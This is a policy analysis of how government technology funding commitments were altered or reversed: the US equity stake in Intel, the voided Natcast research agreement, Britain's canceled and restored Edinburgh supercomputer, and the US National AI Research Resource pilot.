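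Under the escrow terms, if the government has not paid all the Secure Enclave money when Intel's eligibility ends, it still receives half of the remaining escrowed shares for free, whatever the reason for nonpayment, and Intel cancels the other half. The government could pay $3.17 billion for 158.7 million shares or pay nothing for 79.4 million. On share value alone, paying is better when the stock is above $40. Trump's valuation implied a price of about $25, so at first the government had a financial incentive not to pay. It presumably wants the military chips, though, which is a reason to pay.

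### Whether the law allowed it

The law behind the program lets Commerce provide direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, but does not mention buying shares. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Commerce says its discretion over grant payments allows it to require equity in exchange. The program's funding notice also allowed flexible agreements called "other transactions", which gives that argument some support.

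Critics point out that Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to the CHIPS Act that would have required this kind of equity, and it did not pass. This is limited evidence, because Congress could have rejected a requirement while leaving Commerce free to ask for shares. A better argument is that Congress usually gives explicit authorization when it wants an agency to own shares. *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by the first US assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, makes this argument and notes that Congress has given such authority to only a handful of agencies, including the Small Business Administration. Congress also passed legislation for the bank and car company bailouts of 2008, when the government last took large stakes in private companies.

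Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) adds that Congress canceled other Biden-era spending in 2025 but left the CHIPS grants in place, and argues that money the government has granted belongs to the recipient. That overstates Intel's position, because Intel had not yet earned the unpaid installments. Its contract entitled it to them if it met the milestones, and Commerce used the unpaid money to get something the contract did not require.

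No court has decided the question, partly because the company most affected signed the deal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, challenged the deal in March 2026, suing Intel's directors, Lutnick and Commerce on the company's behalf. Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Paisner says the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers say the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court will hold a hearing on December 10, 2026.

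Intel gave the government shares in exchange for getting its money early. It told investors in its August 2025 filing that courts, Congress or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable", and that the Commerce Department can change the agreement on its own to comply with future federal laws. The deal reduced the political risk to Intel's funding but created another that could last as long as the government owns the stock.

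### The argument over equity

Lutnick's main defense was that Biden's grants gave taxpayers no return. Wolf Street's *Big Fuss in the Media about the Government’s 10% Stake in Intel* (2025) argues that taxpayers are no worse off than under Biden's deal if Intel fails, and far better off if it succeeds. Intel's stock price has so far supported the second claim. On July 15, 2026, the government's stake was worth about $44.6 billion, five times the sum it paid or promised. That gain could shrink. Shareholders sued Intel in November after its stock fell 29%, according to Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026).

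Under the original contract, if Intel had stopped building, the Commerce Department would have kept the unpaid installments and might have recovered some of the earlier ones. Under the new contract, the department paid the remaining $5.7 billion immediately. Taxpayers gave up that protection against unfinished factories in return for a stake in the company, which is a good trade only if Intel does well.

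*The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that taking equity defeats the purpose of the grants, which was to cover the extra cost of building in the United States. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion in Asia and $11.5 billion in Arizona. A $1.5 billion grant makes the two equally attractive. If the government takes $1.5 billion of shares in return, the company's existing owners are again $1.5 billion worse off for choosing Arizona. Intel made a similar point in its filing, warning that its business would lose the benefit of the lower costs that grants provide. It also warned that other governments might ask to convert their grants into shares.

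The objection is strongest for new projects, where the company can still choose to build abroad. Intel had already spent billions on its US factories, so taking shares from it probably had less effect on where it built. The damage is more likely to appear in the terms the next company demands before it trusts a US award. GlobalFoundries, another large recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it, and Intel was one of only two recipients whose amended awards included equity. That limits the harm to the program's credibility, though a company can't know in advance whether the government will take a stake in it.

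Opinion crossed party lines. Sanders backed the Intel plan, according to Slashdot's *Trump Confirms US Is Seeking 10% Stake In Intel*, three years after his own amendment failed. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the CHIPS Act, objected when Commerce took equity in USA Rare Earth, according to Consilium Law, a legal website. The former Pentagon official agrees that the legal basis is weak, but argues that if Congress set clear rules against favoritism and conflicts of interest, public stakes could help secure supplies the military needs.

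### Which conditions survived

Biden's Commerce Department had attached conditions to the awards that went beyond building factories. Which conditions lasted depended largely on whether the law or Commerce had imposed them.

| Condition | Main source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare for employees | Commerce | Removed in amendments to workforce terms |
| Other workforce commitments | Commerce and the law | Looser for nine companies, and Intel keeps only what the law requires |
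| Profit sharing | Commerce | Removed or revised for a few projects, including Intel's |
| Milestones and deadlines | Contracts, with target dates required by law | Changed for two companies, and removed for Intel |
| Limits on expanding chip production in countries such as China | The law | Kept, including for Intel |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | The law | Kept, including for Intel |
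| Ban on using awards for dividends or share buybacks | The law | Kept, including for Intel |

The profit-sharing terms covered 27 of the original 40 projects. If a project earned more than an agreed threshold, the company would pay the government a share of the excess (the median share was 22%). Commerce set the thresholds well above the expected profits and did not expect to collect. The terms were meant to stop companies from understating their likely profits to get bigger grants, since a company that did so might have to pay later. GAO counts only two projects that lost these terms and one with revised terms. That looks low, because Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 describes the removal as applying to each of its projects.

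Dropping the terms probably cost taxpayers little, since the companies had already made their projections and Commerce had already set the grants. But such terms only influence applicants who believe that a later government will enforce them, and the next group of applicants has seen Commerce drop them.

Commerce could not waive the limits on foreign expansion in a contract. Intel still can't expand chip production in certain countries beyond what the law allows, and it may have to repay some or all of the award if it breaks this or the other remaining rules. The law also requires target dates for starting and finishing each project, which may explain why Commerce declared Intel's factories complete instead of excusing Intel from building them.

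## The canceled National Semiconductor Technology Center contract

The Trump administration kept the CHIPS Act's factory awards but canceled most of its research awards. By July 2026 the cancellations came to $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research, according to GAO. A single ten-year agreement with Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, accounted for $7.4 billion of that. The Biden administration had written the agreement so that a later government could not easily end it. In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared that the agreement had never been valid and therefore did not need to be terminated.

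### The center and its operator

The law requires Commerce to set up the center with the Defense Department and to operate it as a consortium of public and private members. The center must research and prototype advanced chips, run an investment fund for start-ups and help train workers. Its facilities would have filled the gap between small experiments in university laboratories and research on a company's own production line (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*). Officials used imec as a model, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry.

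Commerce could have run the center itself, but it chose a separate nonprofit because it wanted chip companies, many of them rivals, to see the operator as neutral, and because it hoped the center would last for decades without depending on yearly budgets. It announced this plan in April 2023, before the nonprofit existed. Commerce then picked a selection committee, which chose the trustees who incorporated the nonprofit, Natcast, that October.

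By the summer of 2025 Natcast had 110 employees and 200 members, including Nvidia, Intel and Samsung. Members paid between $1,600 and $990,000 a year in dues. Natcast had chosen three sites. An existing research complex in Albany, New York, would get up to $825 million for work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the smallest features on a chip. Arizona State University would host a new $1.1 billion prototyping facility, and a building in Sunnyvale, California, would serve chip designers.

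### An agreement written for the next government

Natcast signed its first agreements with the Department of Commerce in late 2023 and 2024, but the main commitment came on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of president. That commitment gave Natcast up to $6.3 billion over ten years to run the center, according to the department, in addition to $1.1 billion for chip packaging, which connects finished chips to each other and protects them.

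Commerce Secretary Lutnick objected in a letter to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement required the department to pay in advance, every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones, and was meant to remove the department's discretion over those payments (Lutnick, 2025). He also objected that it left out termination for convenience, which is standard in government contracts, and allowed termination only for certain reasons and under certain procedures. Lutnick called this "purporting to tie future administrations' hands".

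As intended, the contract's written terms protected Natcast from the late reimbursement and easy termination that ordinary grant recipients face.

In practice the department could still withhold money. It reviewed Natcast's annual financial plans, could reject some projects, and had to approve the release of major project funds. Zhang's sources, who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it for the government, said that approvals stopped coming when the Trump administration began. That held back the research agenda, the investment fund and all three facilities. By August 2025 Natcast had drawn only about $50 million, less than 1% of the award.

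### Void from the start

In a letter dated August 25, 2025, Lutnick declared the agreement "void ab initio", or void from the start. If the department had terminated the agreement, it would have had to satisfy the limits on termination or risk a claim for breach. A contract that was never valid isn't subject to those limits, and the government can ask for its money back.

The government had other options. *"Semiconductor slush fund"* (Mui, 2025), a Politico investigation based on interviews with more than 50 people, reports that the Commerce and Defense secretaries could have ended the consortium together. Commerce could also have replaced an operator that neglected its duties. But other agencies had also signed the consortium agreement, and Natcast would have had contractual grounds to sue.

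The department's argument rests on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which Congress passed because agencies had been creating corporations that spent federal money without congressional oversight. Under the act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) that Natcast broke this rule.

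The chip law requires Commerce to establish a center but does not mention a corporation to run it. Congress could have written such a provision, as it did elsewhere in the same legislation when it told the energy secretary to create a nonprofit foundation. The office also found that the department had established Natcast, even though private individuals signed the papers. Commerce had chosen the selection committee and paid for a 249-page guidebook with ready-to-file forms, and the trustees largely copied its model bylaws. One trustee had been a senior counselor to the previous commerce secretary and, by the department's account, had helped choose the committee that then chose her. Finally, Natcast acted as an agency because its only function was to spend federal money on a task Congress had given to Commerce.

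The argument that Commerce created Natcast is strong, but the argument that this unlawful creation made the contract void is weaker. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote only that the illegality "could, under certain circumstances" affect the contracts, and cited two precedents that support different conclusions. In 1947 the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay a farmer for crop insurance that its agent had wrongly promised. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to treat a completed Navy contract as void just because the Navy had broken a law on defense contracting when it signed. Natcast's agreement had barely begun, so the 1999 case would have helped Natcast less. Even so, Lutnick's letter expressed more certainty than the written advice behind it.

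The office had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, while warning that the question was close. In its 2025 opinion, the office withdrew that advice as mistaken and gave little weight to Natcast's reliance on it, reasoning that Natcast's leaders had helped create the organization and so had accepted the risk.

### Natcast's answer, and why no court has ruled

Natcast (2025) replied in a letter to its members, citing the department's weekly, monthly and quarterly reviews, its approval of Natcast's operating budget, 119 milestones and deliverables submitted since April 2024, and a clean audit. Natcast asked the department to use what the members had already built.

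Close government supervision was a reasonable answer to Lutnick's charge that Natcast was an unaccountable "slush fund", but it did not help much with the legal argument. Government control is one of the tests for whether a corporation acts as an agency, so closer supervision made Natcast look more like one. The Office of Legal Counsel added that too little control could also count against a corporation, because Congress had worried about unmonitored spending. Former officials told Mui that the Biden administration had been slow because it followed every rule. Mui adds that the Justice Department's own opinion documents how Commerce had lawyers work through the process of setting up an outside body.

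No court appears to have ruled on the cancellation. Natcast's board debated whether to resist and decided not to sue. A suit would probably have gone to the Court of Federal Claims, where Natcast would have faced the same limits as the clean energy nonprofits. Lutnick had reserved the right to take legal action against Natcast. Arizona's attorney general said she was looking at whether the cancellation was illegal.

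The members had the most to lose but said almost nothing in public. "The companies are scared," one person told Mui, because they were still negotiating with the same department over much larger factory subsidies. IBM and AMD were among those that met Commerce officials to discuss their own research projects. In September 2025 the Arizona congressional delegation (2025), in a letter led by the Republican Andy Biggs, asked Lutnick to reaffirm Arizona's selection for its facilities. But it also praised the administration and asked for an orderly transfer of the center to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that oversees the chip programs. The theory of policy feedback predicts that beneficiaries will defend their benefits. Natcast's beneficiaries defended their own sites and future awards, but hardly anyone defended the institution.

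### What the cancellations cost

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, so this is one of the few clawbacks in the strict sense. But GAO found that $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for closing costs such as leases. That is more than the $50 million Natcast had reportedly drawn by August, and the difference is not explained in either account. GAO also estimated that two or more years of planning time were lost.

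Other research awards followed.

| Program | Sum | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natcast, to run the center | $7.4 billion | Commerce declared the agreement void in August 2025 |
| Institute for digital models of chip production | $285 million | Commerce terminated it for convenience in December 2025 |
| Three chip packaging projects | $100 million each | Commerce terminated one and had not decided on the other two |
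| NIST's own measurement research | $347 million spent by December 2025 | 64 of 65 projects continue, and one is complete |

Commerce also ended its agreement for the $285 million institute run by the nonprofit Semiconductor Research Corporation, using the agreement's termination for convenience clause. The institute closed about two months later, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its employees. Natcast's agreement had no such clause, but Natcast still closed within about a month of Lutnick's letter. The missing clause affected which legal theory Commerce chose but had almost no effect on the outcome.

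A government can stop a milestone-funded project just by not paying, as one packaging award shows. Commerce paid the recipient about $11.3 million for milestones completed through April 2025. The recipient kept completing milestones until February 2026, received nothing for the later ones, and stopped work.

The cancellations may also deter future partners. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two Democrats on the House science committee, wrote that few companies would willingly work with an organization that "cancels its obligations on a whim". They are political opponents of the administration, but a former Commerce official also told Zhang that companies that had spent years on the center would decide not to engage with its replacement.

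#### Albany and Arizona

The Albany facility began operating on July 1, 2025, according to a release from Senator Chuck Schumer's office (Capitol Releases, 2025). Commerce officials attended the ribbon cutting that month. About six weeks later, the Commerce Department canceled Natcast's agreement, which also ended the $825 million subaward.

The complex survived. It has existed since 1997, and New York State, which owns it through a nonprofit, had committed $1 billion of its own. Companies such as IBM and Micron were already partners there. According to *Statement from NY Creates President Dave Anderson*, the complex also has a part in the Trump administration's first research award, which went to xLight. Arizona's facility had a design team but no building, and Natcast had been waiting weeks for Commerce to approve the property deal. After the federal government withdrew its money, Arizona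 State University said the plan depended on it.

### Equity in place of a shared center

In September 2025 NIST invited proposals for chip research worth at least $10 million each. It told applicants that they might have to give the government shares, royalties, patent licenses or some other return. NIST staff described this as "a more venture capital-style approach". The month before, Intel had agreed to give the government shares in return for its factory grants.

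By July 2026 Commerce had made three final awards on these lines, all in return for equity. SandboxAQ received $500 million to search for new chip materials with AI, I-Pulse $250 million for chips that withstand harsh conditions, and xLight $150 million for a new lithography light source. In September five more companies signed final awards worth up to $775 million for quantum computing, again in return for equity (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026). Four makers of power semiconductors followed in October with up to $389 million (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). In November Atom Computing signed for up to $100 million and Diraq for up to $38 million. Together these awards total up to about $2.2 billion, a little over a quarter of what Commerce canceled.

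The money now pays for individual companies' own work, whereas any member of the center could have applied to use the Albany machines. These included the newest lithography tool, a roughly $400 million machine that few start-ups or universities could buy. One former official told Zhang that neither approach was right or wrong, because a government can either spend the money quickly and let industry take over or try to build an institution that lasts for decades. The equity awards move faster, and taxpayers will share in any success, but two former Commerce officials expected the awards to favor product development over the risky early research that companies tend to neglect.

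The legality of the new awards is also disputed. When Commerce announced preliminary versions of the quantum awards in May 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren called them illegal because Congress had provided the money for microelectronics research (*Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use of CHIPS*, 2026). Her objection is probably weaker for the largest of the September awards, which went to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Commerce's reading of its own powers has also shifted. In the Natcast opinion, the Justice Department held that the general authority to enter "other transactions" could not justify creating a corporation, yet Commerce relies on similarly general authority to take shares. The two positions are awkward to hold together but compatible, because the 1945 act requires specific authorization only for corporations that act as agencies.

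### What the law still requires

In April 2026 Commerce issued a new charter under which it will run the center itself. That answers the Justice Department's objection, since no outside corporation is involved. Commerce also amended the 2025 solicitation to create the investment fund, which lets it buy stakes in companies without requiring them to carry out a particular research project.

GAO compared the charter with the statute and found large gaps. The charter names the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May 2026 Commerce officials said they had not yet engaged with any of them. The statute ties the center's research to a national strategy for microelectronics, but the charter does not mention that strategy. Commerce set up the investment fund without the private partners that Congress required, and it had no details of how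 it would train workers. It had also let the industry advisory committee lapse in November 2025.

Commerce still has these duties after canceling Natcast's contract, because they apply no matter who runs the center. But the statute gives Natcast's former members no obvious way to force the department to carry them out. GAO asked Commerce for plans and timelines for the center, the packaging program and the committee by August 2027, and Commerce agreed to all three.

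## Britain's canceled and restored supercomputer

Britain's previous Conservative government had promised the University of Edinburgh an £800 million supercomputer. Unlike Natcast, which had a signed contract written to survive a change of government, the university had only an announcement when Labour took office in July 2024. The new government dropped the project within a month. Ten months later, the same Labour ministers promised a very similar machine. Two smaller computers for AI research, which were already funded, went ahead throughout.

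### Announced, canceled and announced again

The Edinburgh machine would have been an exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second, about 50 times the speed of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer the university already hosted. In *National Supercomputing* (2025), Mark Parsons, director of the university's supercomputing center, EPCC, traces the project to a working group that finished a first draft of the business case in August 2019. The business department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, commissioned a business case but did not approve it, according to *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), an audit by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

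In March 2023 an independent review urged the government to start building an exascale supercomputer immediately so that Britain would have one by 2026. That month the chancellor, who heads the Treasury, announced £900 million for exascale and AI computing. In October the government chose Edinburgh as the site and planned to have the machine running in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

On August 2, 2024, the new government confirmed it was shelving £1.3 billion of technology spending. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* lists £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a public program that gives researchers free time on AI supercomputers. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for its machine.

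In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at the same site (Computer Weekly, *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*). Construction began in June 2026, and by late September the builders had finished the steel frame. UKRI invited bids for the computer itself at the end of July, almost six months later than planned. EPCC (2026) expects UKRI to pick a supplier in early 2027 and researchers to start using the machine in the first quarter of 2028.

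### Whether the money had ever existed

Peter Kyle, the science secretary who canceled the first project, denied that he had cut anything. He told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it. According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he said that nobody could show him a document from his department confirming the funding. He therefore saw three options: take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on as if the project were happening, or ask the Treasury for money that was not there.

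The Conservatives replied that there was room in the budget. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, told the BBC that officials had advised ministers before the election that the department would probably underspend that year. Even if so, one year's underspend could have covered only the first payments on a machine that would take several years to build and run. The National Audit Office also found that from November 2023 UKRI was stopping its infrastructure projects from spending money earlier than planned, to stay within its overall budget. UKRI therefore probably did not have hundreds of millions of pounds to spare.

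The best evidence for Kyle's position comes from John Womersley, an adviser to the university, who told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead.

Kyle overstated his case when he said he had cut nothing. The chancellor made the promise in a Budget, so a missing document from the science department does not show that the government never made it. In August, his own department had described the decision as one of several "difficult and necessary spending decisions", and the auditors attributed the cancellation to short-term affordability. The same government committed up to £750 million to the supercomputer the following summer.

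The dispute matters beyond the two parties because British governments announce projects well before they fund them. The Treasury allocates money to departments in a Spending Review, usually for several years at a time. For a large project, the department and the Treasury must then approve a business case before the buyer can invite bids and sign a contract. According to Parsons's timeline, the Edinburgh project was still revising its business case and preparing to buy in August 2024. In American terms, it had neither an appropriation nor an obligation, and canceling it apparently broke no supplier contract.

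The Conservatives had announced about £1.6 billion for the Edinburgh machine and the AI Research Resource together. The new government kept £300 million of that, telling The Herald that this money was safe because it was already in place and had been distributed.

An unfunded announcement can still lead people to make worse decisions. Womersley said Britain had stayed out of the European Union's supercomputing program because having its own machine would guarantee it full access. Germany's exascale computer, Jupiter, opened through that program in 2025, while Britain had neither its own exascale computer nor a share in Jupiter.

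The 2025 promise is firmer because it came in a Spending Review, and the department has since allocated £750 million to build the system and run it for five years. But four months after the announcement, UKRI (2025) warned suppliers that the tender date still depended on the department and the Treasury approving the business case. It estimated that the computer would cost £300–330 million, including tax. Nobody will sign the contract for the computer before 2027, so the government has so far committed to the building but not to what goes inside it. The danger of cancellation should pass fairly soon, because the next general election can be as late as August 2029, more than a year after the service is due to open.

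The Treasury can make longer commitments. In July 2025, for example, it approved at least £287 million over ten years for the National Quantum Computing Centre, a laboratory that tests prototype quantum computers. But the auditors found only two programs under the science department whose budgets run past the current Spending Review.

### Reasons for canceling, and the replies

The government defended the cancellation almost entirely on financial grounds. Reeves had just said that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances, and the science department said it faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". Kyle promised that his own plans would be "fully funded and fully costed". The argument has some merit, because if he had continued to announce the machine without a budget for it, universities would have kept planning around a date nobody could meet.

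Critics objected more to the message the cancellation sent than to the accounting behind it. One technology founder warned that lower investment would push entrepreneurs to the United States, and another called the decision "idiotic". Womersley compared it to the cancellation of part of the HS2 railway line and said it showed that the Treasury was "very much in charge". Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called for a long-term plan that would survive changes of government.

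Womersley also said that for every problem that needs an exascale machine, ten need a tenth of its power and a hundred need a hundredth, so a country shouldn't put too much of its money into the very fastest computer. On that view, a government short of money could reasonably have bought several medium-sized machines. This argument would have given ministers a better defense than the one they used, but they did not take it up, and in 2025 they went back to one very large computer at Edinburgh.

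The reasons ministers restored the project are harder to establish. The university's principal, Peter Mathieson, lobbied ministers and told staff that he would press for the money to be reinstated. The university had a working center, thousands of ARCHER2 users and the support of the Scottish government, so the theory that beneficiaries defend programs fits reasonably well. But ministers also wanted more public computing. In January 2025, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government committed to expanding public AI computing at least 20-fold by 2030. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that regulators keep their promises because they need future investment, and their account predicts that a government in this position will restore what it canceled. The Trump administration had no such reason to restore the clean energy grants.

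### What the interruption cost

The university is now using the £31 million building that looked like a waste in 2024. EPCC's history of the site lists only one new computer room before the current work, added in December 2020 along with a much larger power supply. If that room is the £31 million building, the university built it almost three years before the government chose Edinburgh, partly to house a separate data service. Builders are now increasing the room's capacity from 6 megawatts to 30.

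The power supply proved more useful than the room because a new grid connection in Britain can take several years. The auditors concluded that the replacement machine can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection.

The cancellation delayed the supercomputer by an estimated year and a half, less than the gap between the two opening dates suggests. The first machine was due in 2025 and the second will open in early 2028, but the 2025 date was already unachievable when Labour took office because the project had no supplier. The current schedule allows 18 to 20 months between inviting bids and opening the service. If the Conservatives' project had gone out to bidders at the end of 2024, the same schedule would have had it running by about the summer of 2026. Earlier governments had lost more time than the cancellation did, taking four years to get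 from the first draft of the business case to the choice of a site.

The year and a half came at a bad time, because ARCHER2 closed on November 20, 2026, and its replacement will not be switched on until December 2027. That leaves Britain without a national supercomputer for about 13 months. UKRI chose the closing date. In EPCC's newsletter, Parsons called the decision inexplicable, though he runs the center that hosted ARCHER2. The auditors point out that suppliers become unwilling to support supercomputers after about five years, which may partly explain the decision.

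In September 2025 NERC, the research council for environmental science, warned applicants that it could not guarantee computing time after November 2026 and advised them to look to other public machines or commercial services (NERC, 2025). UKRI has moved some ARCHER2 projects to National Compute Resources, a group of smaller university computers. The ARCHER2 user guide lists six of these, but when the guide was written only one, which like ARCHER2 is in Edinburgh, had a route open to academics in general. The guide also points users to the European program that Britain had stayed out of.

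Edinburgh Innovations' *UK's supercomputer delivers £8 to economy for every £1 spent* (2026) reports an independent estimate that ARCHER2 produced £4.2 billion of benefits in five years. That is £840 million a year, or about £910 million over the 13-month gap, which is a rough upper limit on the loss. The real loss is surely much smaller, because some of the work has moved to other machines and some will happen later. The estimate also includes the benefits of research that cost £400 million to fund, and that money can pay for other research in the meantime.

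The delay did make it possible to use newer chips. The 2024 design needed 24,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. In May 2025 Parsons expected that 8,000 to 12,000 of the chips available by early 2027 would reach the same speed, although with less memory. Researchers have also used the time to adapt their software to this kind of machine.

The new machine may still be slower than the one Labour canceled. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gives a speed of at least a billion billion calculations per second, known as exascale, but the National Audit Office thinks the machine will reach that only in the best case. Parsons had argued for at least twice exascale speed, to make up for the newer chips' smaller memory and maintain the amount of scientific work the machine could do. The main world ranking of supercomputers listed five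 exascale machines in November 2026.

### The two machines that carried on

The AI Research Resource is a useful comparison because the same department lost part of it to the same cuts on the same day. Its first stage paid for Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol.

| Project | Sum | Position in August 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, first stage | £300 million | Money distributed, Dawn installed, Isambard-AI under construction | Continued, and both machines were open by summer 2025 |
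| AI Research Resource, extra funding | £500 million | Announced | Canceled, then replaced in 2025 by a pledge of more than £1 billion |
| Edinburgh exascale machine | £800 million | Announced, with a site but no supplier | Canceled, then replaced in 2025 by up to £750 million |

Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, the university went from the idea to a working machine in less than two years, while supercomputers of that size normally take three to five. That speed protected the project because, by the time a new government was looking for savings, the money had been spent and there was little left to cancel.

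The official evaluation of the program, by the consultancy London Economics, came out in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that the consultants judged the program's start a success and the speed of its set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said access had led to a new innovation, product or service, and most thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying.

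Much of this evidence comes from users' own accounts of a free service, and the department that runs the program paid for the study. The figures on use are more reliable. The evaluation found that the machines had enough capacity for everyone during the period it covered, but demand was starting to approach the limit as the government also gave computing time to start-ups.

Meanwhile, both machines are falling behind, though neither has slowed down. In November 2025 Isambard-AI was 11th and Dawn was 92nd on the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. A year later they were 15th and 117th. TOP500's *Dawn* lists the Cambridge machine at about 19.5 million billion calculations per second on every list since it entered at 40th place in November 2023. Dawn has lost 25 to 27 places every year since. The latest drop came even though the November 2026 list had only 27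 new machines, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

ARCHER2 has almost exactly the same measured speed as Dawn, but because it opened two years earlier, it entered the list 18 places higher, at 22nd. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late, and the National Audit Office calculated that it would have ranked 13th if it had been on time.

A lower rank does not make a computer less useful for most work. A biologist who uses Dawn for a day gets as much computing as in 2023. The ranking also omits machines whose owners do not enter them, and it measures performance on one standard calculation that is not an AI task. Rank matters most to researchers competing with groups abroad on problems that need the most powerful computers, and governments buy the fastest machines for these researchers.

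Public compute needs a new purchase every few years to keep up, so it depends on political support much more often than a road or a dam does. Cambridge has already added a machine, which entered the TOP500 list in June 2026 at 68th with nearly twice Dawn's speed. The same month, the government announced another £750 million AI supercomputer to join Isambard-AI in the AI Research Resource, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. It is due to open in 2030, after the next general election. The first Edinburgh machine was also due to open after the general election that followed its announcement.

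## The US National AI Research Resource

The main US program for sharing AI computing with researchers, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), arranges time on computers that government programs, universities and companies already run. It owns hardly any machines itself, unlike Britain's canceled project, which was a single expensive supercomputer. The Biden administration started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, and it has outlasted that administration, even though President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the budget of its host, the National Science Foundation (NSF), by more than half. But Congress still has not passed a law establishing it, and it runs on a small fraction of the money its planners wanted.

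### A $2.6 billion plan and a borrowed pilot

In 2020 Congress set up a task force to plan a shared resource for AI research. In its final report in January 2023, the task force warned that advanced AI research increasingly required computing power and data that only large technology companies and a few rich universities could afford. It proposed one website where researchers could apply for a mix of supercomputers, commercial cloud services, datasets, software and training.

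The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing and other resources in rounds of $750 million every two years, so that new machines would arrive as older ones became outdated. A central organization to run the program would cost $55–65 million a year.

Congress did not appropriate the money. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot using whatever resources federal agencies and willing companies could contribute. NSF launched it with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to GrantExec's grants listing *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

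The pilot has run mostly on computers owned by others. When NSF and the Energy Department chose the first 35 projects in May 2024, 27 got time on university supercomputers that NSF had already paid for under other programs. The other eight used Energy Department systems, including Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee that its laboratory shut down later that year. Nvidia pledged computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits, together about 2% of what the task force wanted to spend on resources. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's computing infrastructure office, called the partners' contributions "critical" in a statement that Tech Brew (2025) quoted.

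### How a researcher gets time

A biologist at a small college who wants to train a model on microscope images applies through the NAIRR website with a short proposal. It describes the project and the machine or cloud service the work needs. Reviewers check that the project fits the program and that the request is realistic. A successful applicant gets an allocation, such as hours on AI chips or cloud credit, usually for up to a year. The award includes no cash, so the biologist still needs a grant or a salary to do the work. Teachers can also apply for computing time for their classes.

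NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch. The San Diego Supercomputer Center reports about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, over the first two and a half years (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The higher number probably includes teachers. The British counterpart had supported 414 projects by the time of its evaluation, in a country with about a fifth of the US population.

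The program's unmet demand is harder to measure. Neither count includes applicants whom reviewers turned down, or researchers who chose a smaller question because they expected to get a smaller machine. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* provides indirect evidence. It finds that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of the hardware are both growing faster than public investment. This supports the task force's diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many good AI projects lacked the computing they needed.

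### No law and no line in the budget

No law directs an agency to run NAIRR. The 2020 act only set up the task force, and the pilot came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. NSF kept the pilot going under its general power to support research. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed the idea in modest terms, calling for a "lean and sustainable" operation.

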